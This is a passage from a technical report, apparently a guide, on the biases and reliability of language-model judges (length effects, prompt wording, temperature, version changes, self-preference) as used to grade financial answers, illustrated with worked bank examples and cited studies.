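where $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$ converts log-odds into a probability. The formula has three parts:

- $\theta_m - \theta_b$ is the difference in general quality between the two models.
- The middle term is the effect of length. $\ell_m$ and $\ell_b$ are the lengths of the two answers, $s$ is the standard deviation of the difference between them, and $\phi$ is the strength of the judge's preference. The function tanh levels off, so an answer that is 2,000 words longer counts for little more than one that is 1,000 words longer.
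- In the last term, $\gamma_x$ is the difficulty of the question, and $\psi_m$ and $\psi_b$ describe how each model copes with difficulty.

The researchers fit the formula to the judge's verdicts, set the middle term to zero, and average the resulting probabilities over all the questions to get the length-controlled win rate.

The correction made the benchmark much harder to game by changing answer length. Prompting GPT-4 Turbo to be concise or verbose moved its raw win rate between 22.9% and 64.3%, but its length-controlled win rate only between 41.9% and 51.6%. The benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by public votes, rose from 0.94 to 0.98.

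An invented example shows the calculation without the difficulty term. A bank compares two candidate models, Alpha and Beta, on 200 loan questions. On 100 of them, the answers are equally long, and Alpha wins 55. On the other 100, Alpha's answer is 340 words longer, and Alpha wins 69. Alpha's raw win rate is 62%.

The length differences are 0 for half of the questions and 340 for the other half, so $s$ is 170 and the tanh term for the longer answers is tanh(2) ≈ 0.964. A 55% chance of winning corresponds to log-odds of 0.20, which is the difference in quality. A 69% chance corresponds to 0.80, so

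$$\phi = \frac{0.80 - 0.20}{0.964} \approx 0.62$$

With the length term set to zero, Alpha's chance of winning is $\sigma(0.20) \approx 55\%$ on every question, so its win rate falls from 62% to 55%.

The formula would fit some judges badly. It depends on the difference between two lengths, so it cannot represent a penalty that applies only to answers under 60 words, like the one Chang and colleagues proposed. It also uses one value of $\phi$ for each pair of models. If a bank pooled translations, where the judge picked shorter answers, with analyses of filings, where it picked longer ones, the estimate of $\phi$ might be near zero and correct neither bias.

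### When the extra words disclose a risk

The correction from 62% to 55% is right if Alpha filled its extra 340 words with company history. But if each of those 100 loans had a serious hidden risk, such as a buyer that could cancel its contract in June, and Alpha used the extra words to explain the risk while Beta left it out, then the judge had good reason to prefer Alpha and the fair win rate is 62%. The regression has the same lengths and verdicts as inputs in both cases, so it still returns 55% and removes 14 wins that Alpha earned. Comparing only answers of equal length gives the same wrong result, because it keeps just the 100 questions without a hidden risk.

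A regression can't separate the effect of length from the effect of disclosure in these data, even with a variable for whether each answer discloses the risk, because Alpha's answers are longer on exactly the questions where they disclose more. As with the short investment rationales, separating the two effects would require padded and compact rewrites of the same answers.

Suppose the padding test shows that 340 words of background raise an answer's chance of beating an equally good rival from 50% to 54%, or 0.16 in log-odds. The bank can then subtract 0.16 instead of the full 0.60. On the questions where Alpha wrote more, its chance of winning falls from 69% to about 65%, so it keeps most of the credit for the disclosures. Its overall win rate is 60%.

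*Auditing the Judge* similarly estimates each bias from deliberate rewrites, then removes the estimated effect from the judge's verdicts. According to EconoTimes, this corrected only about 31.8% of the shifts caused by the biases. The estimate also depends on the quality of the rewrites. A rewrite that adds useful content would make the correction too strong, as does estimating the bias from natural differences in length.

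If every sound answer must mention a particular risk, the bank can avoid the problem by grading that disclosure separately. The judge would mark whether the answer warns about the June cancellation, and the bank would apply the length correction only to the rest of the score.

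## How the wording of the grading prompt changes scores

Editing the grading prompt, for example to tell a judge to ignore length or to grade one disclosure separately, can change scores that the edit was not meant to affect. Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, saw this with a judge that scored answers from a financial advisory assistant. When its researchers added one scored example to the prompt, such as an answer worth 4 points, the scores of unrelated answers shifted.

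The researchers don't report the size of the shift, so on its own this is only an anecdote. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Dou and colleagues, 2025) followed it up with a controlled experiment on general answers.

### Reordering and relabelling the scores

Li and colleagues write the grading prompt as

$$P = (T, I, [A], R)$$

where $T$ is the task description, $I$ is the question with the answer to grade, $A$ is an optional reference answer with its score, and $R$ is the rubric, which describes each score from 1 to 5. They kept $I$ fixed and changed the rest in three ways:

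- They listed the score descriptions from 5 down to 1, or in random order.
- They replaced the numerals 1 to 5 with letter grades or Roman numerals.
- They added a reference answer with a stated score.

Five judges graded about 5,400 answers from four benchmarks at temperature zero. The flip rate here is the share of answers that got a different score than under the standard prompt, which lists the scores from 1 to 5 and has no reference answer. The ranges in the table cover the benchmarks and both versions of each change.

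| Judge | Order of descriptions changed | Score labels changed | Reference worth 5 points added |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 19–28% | 16–23% | 46% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 22–39% | 18–26% | 39–45% |
| Qwen3-32B | 26–34% | 24–52% | 38–45% |
| Qwen3-8B | 32–46% | 28–40% | 36–41% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 23–33% | 17–27% | 35–49% |

Most of the changes in GPT-4o's scores were small. When the order was reversed on the largest benchmark, the scores that changed moved by 1.2 points on average.

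The last column should be interpreted differently from the other two because a reference answer gives the judge new information. In a separate run that included the reference and took the majority of three scores, GPT-4o's Spearman correlation with human scores was 0.605 on one benchmark and 0.634 on another, compared with 0.567 and 0.553 under the standard prompt. Some of the 46% of scores that changed were therefore probably corrections.

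References worth between 1 and 4 points had a less desirable effect. DeepSeek-V3 and the two Qwen3 judges tended to give the answer a score similar to the reference's. Something similar happened with the advisory assistant, although the 4-point example there was unrelated to the answers being graded.

Changing the order or the labels hardly affected GPT-4o's agreement with people. The correlation stayed between 0.563 and 0.595 on the first benchmark and between 0.553 and 0.575 on the second, even though about a fifth of the individual scores changed. The different prompts seem to produce errors of about the same size, but on different answers. So if a bank set the pass mark for credit memos at 4 points, some memos would pass or fail depending on how it had laid out the rubric.

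Li and colleagues recommend unconventional layouts, such as listing the scores from 5 down to 1, but their results only weakly support this. The reversed order raised GPT-4o's correlation with the reference scores on the two benchmarks scored by humans and lowered it on the two scored by GPT-4.1. Random order, which they advise against, raised the correlation on three of the four.

Labels can matter more when a high score means something bad. In *LLM Judges Are Unreliable*, an essay for the Collective Intelligence Project, Padolsey reports that judges rating one text for sexism gave it an average of 1.68 on a scale from 1 to 5, but the equivalent of 3.17 on a scale from A to E. He suggests that models learn from sources such as star ratings that higher is better, and so understate bad traits. A bank that asks a judge to rate a loan's risk from 1 to 5 could have the same problem.

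### Separating wording from random variation

Li and colleagues did not rerun the standard prompt, so an unknown part of their flip rates is random variation, which can occur even at temperature zero.

*JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) measured both effects on 880 general items with 25 judges. Each judge received two equivalent wordings, each of them twice. For example, one prompt asked whether a statement was "factually correct" and the other whether it was "accurate". The effect of rewording is how much lower a judge's agreement with itself is across the two wordings than on the same prompt repeated. The table shows six of the judges on two of the four tasks.

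| Judge | Coherence, 1–5: same prompt | Coherence, 1–5: reworded | Factuality, yes/no: same prompt | Factuality, yes/no: reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 99.8% | 79.2% | 100.0% | 95.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.6% | 73.6% | 99.0% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 90.2% | 84.0% | 99.2% | 97.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 97.6% | 70.4% | 99.6% | 95.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 72.8% | 56.0% | 91.2% | 85.2% |
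| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 67.0% | 61.6% | 90.8% | 88.8% |

Among judges with at least 90% agreement on the same prompt, rewording the prompt lowered agreement by 18.1 percentage points for coherence and 5.7 points for factuality. When the researchers merged the ratings into two groups, 1 to 3 and 4 to 5, the drop for coherence shrank to 7.4 points. Much of the instability therefore comes from having five possible scores, and most of the changes were between neighbouring scores.

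The DeepSeek row shows why the rerun is necessary. This judge's grades changed on a third of the summaries even when the prompt stayed the same. That left little agreement for rewording to reduce, so the apparent drop of only 5 points doesn't show that wording has little effect. Qwen3-8B, one of the judges in Li's experiment, changed its grades on 27% of the summaries when the prompt stayed the same. Much of its flip rate of 28% to 46% in that experiment could therefore be random variation, while Qwen3-32B's flips probably came mostly from the wording.

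*Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Subasic, Levert and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar test at the freelancing company Upwork that included GPT-4o, whereas JudgeSense had no OpenAI judges. Five judges graded answers, dialogues and summaries with an original prompt and four paraphrases, at a temperature close to zero. When an unchanged prompt was repeated five times, agreement (Fleiss' kappa) was 0.89. Across the five wordings, kappa averaged 0.40 in the paper's breakdown by task and judge, while human annotators given the same reworded instructions reached 0.80. Repeating an unchanged prompt at temperature 0.7 gave 0.39, so ordinary sampling reduced agreement about as much as rewording did.

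Some of these paraphrases may have changed the task slightly. One prompt asks whether a response is "understandable", and another asks whether it is "clear and easy to comprehend", which is arguably a higher standard. People who compared the prompts rated their equivalence at 76 out of 100. A bank can also change the task without realizing it when it replaces "sound recommendation" with "well-supported recommendation".

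How much the wording matters also depends on how clear-cut the question is. Yagubyan gave GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini two equivalent templates for comparing pairs of good answers, with 20 runs of each, and the majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases. Krumdick and colleagues found little change after rephrasing a prompt that asked whether answers were correct. *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro with two prompts. In 439 of 495 cases (89%), the model either matched the human score with both prompts or differed from it with both. Where it differed with both, the two prompts may still have produced different scores.

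### An investor's choice and a promised dividend

*LLM-as-evaluator in Strategy Research* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2026) tested rewording on a question closer to finance. GPT-4o acted as an investor and chose which of two business models was more likely to succeed. The researchers ran each of five wordings 20 times at temperature 1 and recorded the probability the model gave each choice.

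Replacing "likely" with "probable" made no significant difference. Moving the phrase about the investor's viewpoint from the start of the question to the end shifted the probability by 8 to 28 percentage points compared with the other wordings. Asking a different question, which business model was better written, shifted it by about 13 points. The test used only one pair of business models, so the size of the effect may differ for other pairs.

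The April 2026 study *Measurement Risk in Supervised Financial NLP* tested four models on 253 real exchanges between Japanese companies and their investors, taken from the expert-labelled benchmark JF-ICR. The models labelled how firmly each company had committed itself, from −2 (strong refusal) to +2 (strong commitment). The researchers wrote five rubrics, including one with instructions to take the words at face value (literal) and one with instructions to consider what such phrases usually mean in Japanese business (pragmatic).

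In one exchange, an investor asks whether the company would consider raising its dividend next term. The company replies that it takes the point seriously and will "consider it positively". The expert label is +1, which matches the literal reading of the reply as a weak commitment. The reply may also be a polite way of promising nothing, which would make it 0 or even a soft refusal.

At temperature zero, the literal and pragmatic rubrics produced the same label for 70.0% of replies with Claude Sonnet 4.6, 71.5% with Gemini 3.1 Pro, 80.6% with GPT-5.4 and 83.4% with Qwen3-235B. The most common change was from +1 to 0, as in the dividend example.

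Some of this disagreement arises because the models follow their instructions. Under the pragmatic rubric, "we will consider it" is typically a polite deflection, while the literal rubric treats it as a commitment, so a model should change its label when the rubric changes. An investor counting the companies that have promised higher dividends will get a different number from each rubric, and has to decide which reading to use before looking at the results.

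Another pair of rubrics comes closer to testing wording alone. One gave balanced guidance on literal and pragmatic meaning, and the other reduced the prompt to one line per label. Depending on the model, the two rubrics produced the same label for 68% to 81% of replies. This comparison still does not isolate the effect of wording, because the short rubric also omitted guidance and the study did not repeat any prompt under identical settings to measure random variation.

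The models' accuracy was also low. With the balanced rubric, Claude matched the expert label on 61.7% of replies and the other three models matched it on 54% to 56%, while a program that always answered +1 would have matched 54.9%. Labels assigned with low confidence are presumably the easiest to change. In JF-ICR, the model assigns one of five categories to a short reply. Grading a long credit memo involves weighing many points at once, so these percentages may not apply to it.

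### Why repeatable verdicts can depend more on wording

Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026) show in *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* that a judge's verdicts can become more dependent on the prompt's wording as they become more repeatable. If a bank lowers the temperature until its judge gives the same verdict every time, the prompt may still be unreliable.

Suppose two judges each pick the short exporter answer half the time across wordings of the prompt. The first effectively picks at random on every call, whatever the wording. The second always picks the short answer under half of the wordings and the long one under the rest. Repeating one prompt would reveal the first judge's randomness, but the second judge would look perfectly stable.

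Feng and colleagues divide the total disagreement between verdicts into four parts:

$$U_{total} = U_{prompt} + U_{order} + U_{int} + U_{call}$$

The first part comes from the wording and the second from the order of the two answers. $U_{int}$ covers cases where the effect of order depends on the wording, and $U_{call}$ is the random variation between identical calls. If $P_x$ is the set of probabilities of each verdict under wording $x$, averaged over both orders, and $\bar{p}$ is the average over all wordings, then

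$$U_{prompt} = \text{average of } \lVert P_x - \bar{p} \rVert^2$$

Lowering the temperature can reduce $U_{call}$ and raise $U_{prompt}$ even when the judge's underlying preferences stay the same. Suppose a judge picks the short answer with probability 0.6 under one wording and 0.4 under another, regardless of order. The average is 0.5, so $U_{prompt}$ is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02, and $U_{call}$ is 0.48. At temperature zero, the judge always picks the more likely answer, which is the short one under the first wording and the long one under the second, so $U_{call}$ falls to 0 and $U_{prompt}$ rises to 0.5.

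Measuring $U_{prompt}$ is difficult because a few random calls per wording will differ by chance. With $K$ wordings and $R$ calls for each wording and order, the simple estimate is too high by an average of

$$\frac{K-1}{2KR} \times U_{call}$$

The researchers remove this excess by counting how often separate calls with the same prompt agree. They applied the method to 40 general comparisons, with 48 wordings, both orders and four calls of each. The table shows the results for Qwen3.6-27B.

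| Measure | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Variation between identical calls | 0.354 | 0.006 |
| Effect of wording, simple estimate | 0.055 | 0.055 |
| Effect of wording, corrected | 0.011 | 0.054 |
| Effect of answer order | 0.055 | 0.178 |

The corrected effect of wording rose almost fivefold. The simple estimate didn't change, because a fall in random variation offset the increase. The increase was smaller for Gemma 4 31B. Both results held on 320 new comparisons and with 24 new wordings.

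Lowering the temperature made Qwen's verdicts more consistent. Two calls with different wordings gave the same verdict 57% of the time at temperature 1 and 71% at temperature 0. Most of the remaining disagreement came from wording and order.

### When stable verdicts don't improve decisions

Feng and colleagues also tested whether the more stable judge made better decisions. Each decision used four calls, with the answers shown in both orders under each of two wordings. The judge abstained unless one answer received more votes than any other outcome.

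At temperature zero, Qwen's wrong decisions fell by 12.8 percentage points. Its correct decisions also fell by 1.9 points, a change too small to distinguish from zero. Abstentions replaced these decisions. Two-to-two votes rose from 19% to 39% of decisions, mainly because Qwen had become more likely to pick whichever answer came first, so swapping the order gave each answer two votes.

Whether the lower temperature helped therefore depends on what happens after a tie. If a coin toss settled each two-two split, the estimated effect on accuracy changed from a loss of 1.9 points to a gain of 8.0, although that gain was also statistically uncertain. A bank would be more likely to send tied cases to a credit officer. If $c$ is the cost of doing so, as a fraction of the cost of a wrong decision, the estimated change in total cost per decision is

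$$-0.128 + 0.147c$$

With $c = 0.2$, the lower temperature reduces the loss each time by about 0.10 of the loss from a wrong decision, but with $c = 0.9$ it increases the loss slightly. The evidence is firm only for $c$ below about 0.165.

More stable votes can be less accurate, even when the judge favours the right answer overall. Suppose each judge is called four times, two in each order. One judge picks the better exporter answer 60% of the time in either order, so that answer gets at least three votes 47.5% of the time. Another judge always picks the better answer when it comes first, but only 20% of the time when it comes second. Its average is also 60% and its votes vary much less, but the better answer gets at least three votes only 36% of the time. A bank that compared only the variation in votes would choose the less accurate judge.

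Examples in the prompt can have a similar effect. In an exploratory test with Qwen, replacing paraphrased instructions with prompts containing examples made verdicts less dependent on wording but increased the effect of answer order from 0.098 to 0.167. All of these tests used pairwise verdicts on general questions, so they are weak evidence of how a 1-to-10 score for a credit memo would vary.

### Clearer score descriptions

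One way to reduce the influence of wording is to make the grading criteria more specific. For example, "identifies the main risk" could become "states that one buyer accounts for 40% of sales and proposes a way to cover the loss if it stops buying". Chang and colleagues made a similar change to one dimension of ValueBlindBench, and the new description separated good rationales from poor ones more clearly. But they did not paraphrase the old and new descriptions to test whether the numerical version was less sensitive to wording.

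Indirect evidence suggests that concrete criteria make scores less sensitive to wording. In the Upwork study, kappa across wordings averaged 0.47 for whether an answer was correct and 0.69 for whether the evidence supported it, but only 0.26 to 0.39 for the other qualities, such as whether a dialogue was interesting. The merged ratings in JudgeSense suggest that using fewer score levels would probably help too, but a pass-or-fail grade can't distinguish an adequate memo from an excellent one.

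### Averaging over several wordings

Subasic and colleagues tested averaging scores over five prompt wordings on three sets of general answers with human scores. Scores from the default prompt correlated with the human scores at 0.42, 0.47 and 0.49. Averaging raised these correlations substantially, to 0.54, 0.55 and 0.54, but required five times as many grading calls.

The paper reports still higher correlations, up to 0.63, for a rule that accepts a score only when more than half of the wordings agree on it. This rule appears to leave out every answer without a majority score, which was about 41% of answers on rating scales. Those are likely to be the hardest answers to grade, so the comparison with averaging isn't fair. When the researchers used the average for those answers instead of leaving them out, the combined rule beat plain averaging on only one of the three sets.

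As they acknowledge, they also did not compare five wordings with five runs of one wording, so some of the gain may come from grading each answer several times. Repeating one prompt at a temperature near zero would add little, but repeating it at a higher temperature might produce part of the gain.

To save money, the researchers trained a small classifier to predict which answers needed more than one wording, and estimated that this reduced the average from five calls per answer to two. That estimate looks too low because they treated 69% as the share of all answers that need only one call, when it is the share of stable answers that the classifier recognised as stable. On rating scales, only 44% of the default prompt's scores matched the consensus, which would put the average at about three calls.

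*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) points out that the error from choosing one prompt doesn't shrink as the number of questions grows, and that the usual confidence intervals leave it out. Averaging over several wordings can reduce this error. For example, if the choice of wording moves a model's average score with a standard deviation of 0.2 points, grading 1,000 loan questions instead of 100 would leave that figure unchanged, but averaging over four independently chosen wordings would halve it.

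A shift that affects every candidate model's scores equally doesn't change their ranking, as long as all of them are graded with the same prompt. But the shifts aren't always equal. Subasic and colleagues ranked four candidate models with five wordings each. On one set of dialogues the ranking never changed, but on a set of factual questions 43% of the rank positions changed between wordings, and GPT-4o ranked anywhere from first to third. The models may have been close enough in quality for small shifts to reorder them.

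Camuffo and colleagues recommend three to five paraphrases. That may be enough for a better average, but it gives only a rough estimate of how much the wording matters. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) notes this problem with three paraphrases. If the shifts in score follow a normal distribution, the 95% interval for their standard deviation then runs from about half the measured value to six times it. With ten paraphrases, the interval narrows to between 0.7 and 1.8 times the measured value.

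### Fixing and publishing the prompt

A firm that grades every answer with the same prompt can compare later scores with earlier ones, because the prompt's bias, though still present, is the same for all of them. Any substantial edit to the prompt ends this comparability. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) treats a restructured prompt, such as one with its rubric items in a new order, as a new measuring instrument that needs its own reliability check.

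Publishing the prompt also makes it harder to choose a wording for the scores it gives. Trying another wording takes very little effort, so a vendor could test twenty and report the one that ranks its own product first. Camuffo and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers register their prompts before seeing any results. For financial benchmarks, *Measurement Risk in Supervised Financial NLP* advises buyers to ask for the full rubric text along with the scores and their uncertainty.

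Even a small addition to the grading prompt counts as an edit. If a bank adds a 4-point example in June, it should regrade a sample of its May memos with the new prompt before concluding that the June memos are better or worse.

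## How the choice of judge model changes scores and rankings

A bank that changes its judge model needs to regrade a sample of old memos, even if it keeps the same prompt. Two judges can differ in how harshly they grade, how widely they spread their scores, which candidates they score higher and which subjects they grade well, but only some of these differences change a ranking.

### Four differences between judges

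Suppose experts grade answers from three candidate models, Alpha, Beta and Gamma. Half of the questions are about lending and half about derivatives. Four judge models then grade the same answers. The table gives invented average scores out of 10.

| Grader | Alpha | Beta | Gamma | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.4 | 6.8 | 6.0 | Alpha, Beta, Gamma |
| Harsh judge | 6.4 | 5.8 | 5.0 | Alpha, Beta, Gamma |
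| Judge with a wider spread | 8.3 | 7.1 | 5.5 | Alpha, Beta, Gamma |
| Judge from Beta's family | 7.4 | 7.6 | 6.0 | Beta, Alpha, Gamma |
| Judge that errs on derivatives | 6.4 | 6.8 | 7.0 | Gamma, Beta, Alpha |

The harsh judge scores every model one point lower, so the ranking doesn't change. The judge with a wider spread doubles each score's distance from 6.5, so Alpha's lead over Beta looks twice as large. The judge from Beta's family gives Beta an extra 0.8 points, enough to put it first. The judge that errs on derivatives has learned a wrong pricing formula, so it takes two points off Alpha's correct derivatives answers and adds two to Gamma's, which contain the same mistake. This reverses the ranking.

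Harshness still matters if the bank uses a pass mark. With a pass mark of 6, Beta passes with the experts and fails with the harsh judge. Harshness also changes the ranking if different judges grade different candidates. If the harsh judge grades only Alpha, Beta wins by 6.8 to 6.4.

When financial benchmarks switched judges, scores mostly shifted up or down while rankings changed little. In *FinReasoning* (2026), DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B each graded 19 models on financial research tasks. Their scores had correlations of 0.942 and 0.939 on two parts of the benchmark, though one judge was consistently stricter. Both gave somewhat higher scores to models from their own families, DeepSeek-V3 more than Qwen3-235B. *FinTrace* (2026), which tests how models use financial tools, replaced Claude Sonnet 4.6 as judge with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The top model stayed first, and only two pairs of adjacent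 models swapped places. Correlations this high are easier to reach when the models differ widely in quality, and models of similar quality can still change places, as the lower-ranked ones did in ValueBlindBench.

*FORCE-Bench* had GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 grade the same answers from Claude Haiku 4.5. GPT-5.2 was the stricter judge in 14 of the 18 comparisons with a significant difference. Its accuracy scores for queries to a company's accounting system were 0.037 lower on a scale from 0 to 1, which is reassuringly small next to the 0.36 by which Haiku trailed the benchmark's leading agent. But because all the answers came from one Claude model, the comparison can't show whether GPT-5.2 is harsh in general or Claude Opus favours Claude models.

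### Larger judges and newer releases

In July 2026, Yang and colleagues tested whether larger or newer judges grade better. They compared four Qwen3 judges, with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and four successive releases of the commercial model MiniMax, from M2 to M2.7. They used four datasets, none of them financial. The table shows accuracy for the smallest and largest Qwen3 judges and for the best judge in the study.

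| Dataset | Items | Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 32B | Best judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar (worse answer has superficial appeal) | 419 | 46.3% | 67.8% | GLM-5.1, 90.0% |
| PandaLM (general comparisons) | 894 | 77.9% | 76.9% | MiniMax-M2.7, 85.7% |
| Chatbot Arena (public votes) | 1,997 | 62.5% | 68.8% | mimo-v2-pro, 74.2% |
| Judge's Verdict (technical support answers) | 200 | 59.5% | 53.0% | GLM-5.1, 68.0% |

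The only increase in model size that clearly helped was from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, which raised accuracy on LLMBar from 46.3% to 61.7% and also improved results on Chatbot Arena. On the three pairwise datasets, no MiniMax release differed from the one before it by more than 2.2 percentage points, and none of these differences was statistically significant. The newest release, M2.7, changed 14.7% of its LLMBar verdicts when the answers swapped places, the highest rate of the four MiniMax releases.

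A bank that switches to a new release of its judge model might see no change in overall accuracy and still get different verdicts on many individual memos. Two judges that are each right on 85% of pairs could disagree on as many as 30% of them, if they make their mistakes on different pairs.

### Comparing this quarter's scores with last quarter's

Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, measured the effect of updating a judge model by having old and new versions of three open models score the same machine-learning research proposals. They also ran each version twice to see how much the selection of the top 30% changes without an update.

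| Judge update | Change in average score | Turnover in the top 30% | Turnover beyond that of a rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 → 3.6 | 0.33 standard deviations higher | 37% | 12 points |
| Gemma 3 → 4 | 0.11 lower (not significant) | 39% | 35 points |
| Mistral Small 3.1 → 3.2 | 0.45 higher | 59% | 14 points |

Newer judges were not always stricter, contrary to a common assumption. Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although its written comments were specific to each proposal. This was the worst failure, and it did not show in the average. Gemma 4 was stricter than its predecessor on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones, so adding a constant to its scores would not restore the old scale.

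Suppose a bank's credit memos averaged 7.2 last quarter with the old judge and 6.9 this quarter with the new one. To find out whether the memos got worse, the bank has the new judge regrade 100 of last quarter's memos, and their average falls from 7.2 to 6.7. On the new judge's scale, the average rose by 0.2 points between quarters. If the change in score varies between memos with a standard deviation of 1 point, the estimated 0.5-point shift between judges has a margin of error of about 0.2 points, so the bank can dismiss the apparent decline but can't be confident that the memos improved.

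This correction works for the average. To compare individual memos from the two quarters, the bank would have to regrade all of last quarter's. Zhang and Yang propose a test of about 200 calls before any switch, using answers typical of the firm's work and including some known to be sound or flawed:

- If more than half of the answers get the same score, or the new judge barely separates sound answers from flawed ones, don't use it.
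- If the old and new judges order the answers more differently than two runs of either judge do, regrade everything or keep the old judge.
- If only the level has moved, adjust the scores.

GPT-5.5 was 0.73 standard deviations stricter than GPT-5.4 on the larger set of proposals, and the two judges disagreed on 33% of pass-or-fail decisions. Adjusting the scores reduced the disagreement to 19%, which is still high if each decision determines whether a loan is approved.

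Payzun and colleagues advise financial firms to fix the version of the judge. This only delays a change of judge until the provider withdraws the model. Before then, a firm should run the old judge twice on the test answers to measure how much its scores vary between runs, because it can't do this after the model is withdrawn.

### Measuring self-preference

Self-preference is hard to measure because a judge that gives high scores to its own family may be right. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, separate the two by comparing what different judges give to the same family. If $P(j,f)$ is the share of points that judge $j$ gives to answers from family $f$ in pairwise comparisons, with half a point for a tie, the extra support is

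$$P(f,f) - \text{average of } P(j,f) \text{ over the other judges}$$

All four judges gave answers from their own model family a larger share of the points than the other judges did. The Qwen 2.5 judge gave Qwen answers 62.0% of the points, 7.6 percentage points more than the 54.4% they received from the other three judges. The Yi 1.5 judge favoured Yi answers by the same margin, giving them 49.7% compared with 42.1% from the other judges, even though a share near 50% looks neutral. Across the four families, all released in 2024, the difference ranged from 3.4 points for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma.

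Familiarity may explain much of this. Text from a judge's own model family was easier for it to predict, and controlling for that reduced the estimated effect by 61%. A judge may also repeat its own mistakes when grading, which would also explain why Krumdick and colleagues found judges passing their own wrong answers.

Newer judges also show self-preference, though unevenly. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, compared judges' verdicts with a vote of five models on the medical benchmark HealthBench. After allowing for each judge's general strictness, GPT-5 overrated its own answers by 4.6 points out of 100. Claude Sonnet 4.5 overrated its own answers by 1.5 points, but it overrated GPT-5's by more (1.9 points). In a programming test, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to pass its own failing code as failing code from unrelated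 models. That ratio makes the problem look larger than it is because it compares rare errors, and 97% of GPT-5's verdicts were correct.

Self-preference did not appear in every test. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026), ten models judged selections from a shared list of story constraints, which carry no trace of a model's writing style. Self-preference disappeared when the judges didn't know which model had made each selection. When selections were labelled, judges scored those labelled as their own higher and those labelled as another model's lower, even when the labels were false. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) also found no significant self-preference in three model families after using human scores to control for differences in quality.

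A bank should therefore delete model names from the answers before grading, although the models' styles will still be recognisable. It also can't assume that a finding about favouritism on one task holds for another. *FinTrace* reports no favouritism from Claude Sonnet 4.6, but *FrontierFinance* (2026), a benchmark of long financial tasks, left the same model out of an analysis because its judge showed significant self-evaluation bias.

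### ProfBench: comparing bias across providers

*ProfBench* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2025) measured how unevenly judge models grade reports from different models, using expert grades as the reference. The benchmark has 80 tasks in physics, chemistry, finance and consulting. One finance task is to write an investment memo on how a bond programme raised money for vaccination. Experts wrote 15 to 60 criteria for each task and marked whether reports from OpenAI's o3, DeepSeek-R1 and xAI's Grok 4 met each one.

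A judge's bias towards a candidate is the percentage of criteria the judge marks as met minus the percentage the experts mark as met. The bias index is the largest of the judge's three biases minus the smallest. In the table, agreement with experts in finance is a macro-F1 score, which averages performance on met and unmet criteria and has a maximum of 100. The cost covers one run on half of the dataset.

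| Judge | Bias: o3 | Bias: DeepSeek-R1 | Bias: Grok 4 | Bias index | Finance agreement | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | +5.5 | +4.6 | +5.0 | 0.9 | 71.0 | $11.31 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | −14.5 | −2.1 | −0.7 | 13.8 | 66.7 | $0.56 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, no reasoning | −6.5 | −5.2 | −10.2 | 5.0 | 68.1 | $20.06 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +3.1 | +2.8 | +2.1 | 1.0 | 71.9 | $41.46 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, mixed effort | −0.5 | −0.9 | −1.0 | 0.5 | 72.2 | $0.70 |

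GPT-4.1 is lenient to all three candidates by about the same amount, so its index is low and its ranking should be fair. GPT-4.1-nano has the highest index in the table, but it underrates o3, a model from the same provider. The index therefore measures uneven treatment of any kind, including a judge's bias against its own provider's models.

The researchers reduced the bias by choosing a better judge rather than by correcting scores. More reasoning tended to increase the bias index, which for GPT-OSS-120B was 0.6 with low effort and 3.0 with high effort. But high effort improved grading in physics and chemistry and on questions of style, so they used it only for those. The resulting judge matched Gemini 2.5 Pro on overall agreement minus bias, at under 2% of the cost.

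ProfBench chose this combination after seeing the results on the same data, so 0.5 may be too favourable. The index also covers only three candidates. ProfBench uses the judge to grade reports by GPT-OSS-120B itself, but it has no expert grades of those reports with which to check for self-preference.

Judges can also be weak in particular subjects. With high reasoning effort, GPT-5 scored 90.2 for agreement with experts in physics but 69.4 in finance. Llama 4 Maverick scored 64.9 in physics, but its 73.4 in finance was the highest of any judge tested. Some of that lead may be luck, because the comparison included dozens of judges, but a bank that picks a judge by its overall average could easily pick the wrong one for finance.

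### How a judge panel works

Combining several judges can reduce errors that only one of them makes. A bank could set up a panel like this:

1. Choose judges from different families, if possible none of them related to a candidate.
2. Have each judge grade every answer separately with the same prompt.
3. If the judges spread their scores differently, subtract each judge's average and divide by its standard deviation. Otherwise the judge with the widest spread has the most influence.
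4. Take the mean, the median or a majority vote.
5. Send answers on which the judges strongly disagree to an expert.

Suppose the panel in the invented example consists of the judge from Beta's family and two judges that agree with the experts. Beta's mean score is (7.6 + 6.8 + 6.8) / 3 ≈ 7.07, below Alpha's 7.4, so Alpha is first again. Beta's median score is 6.8, the same as the experts' score, so using the median removes the favouritism entirely. But if all three judges have learned the wrong derivatives formula, they all rank Gamma first, and so does the panel.

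The correlation between judges' errors, $\rho$, determines how much a panel of $k$ judges is worth:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

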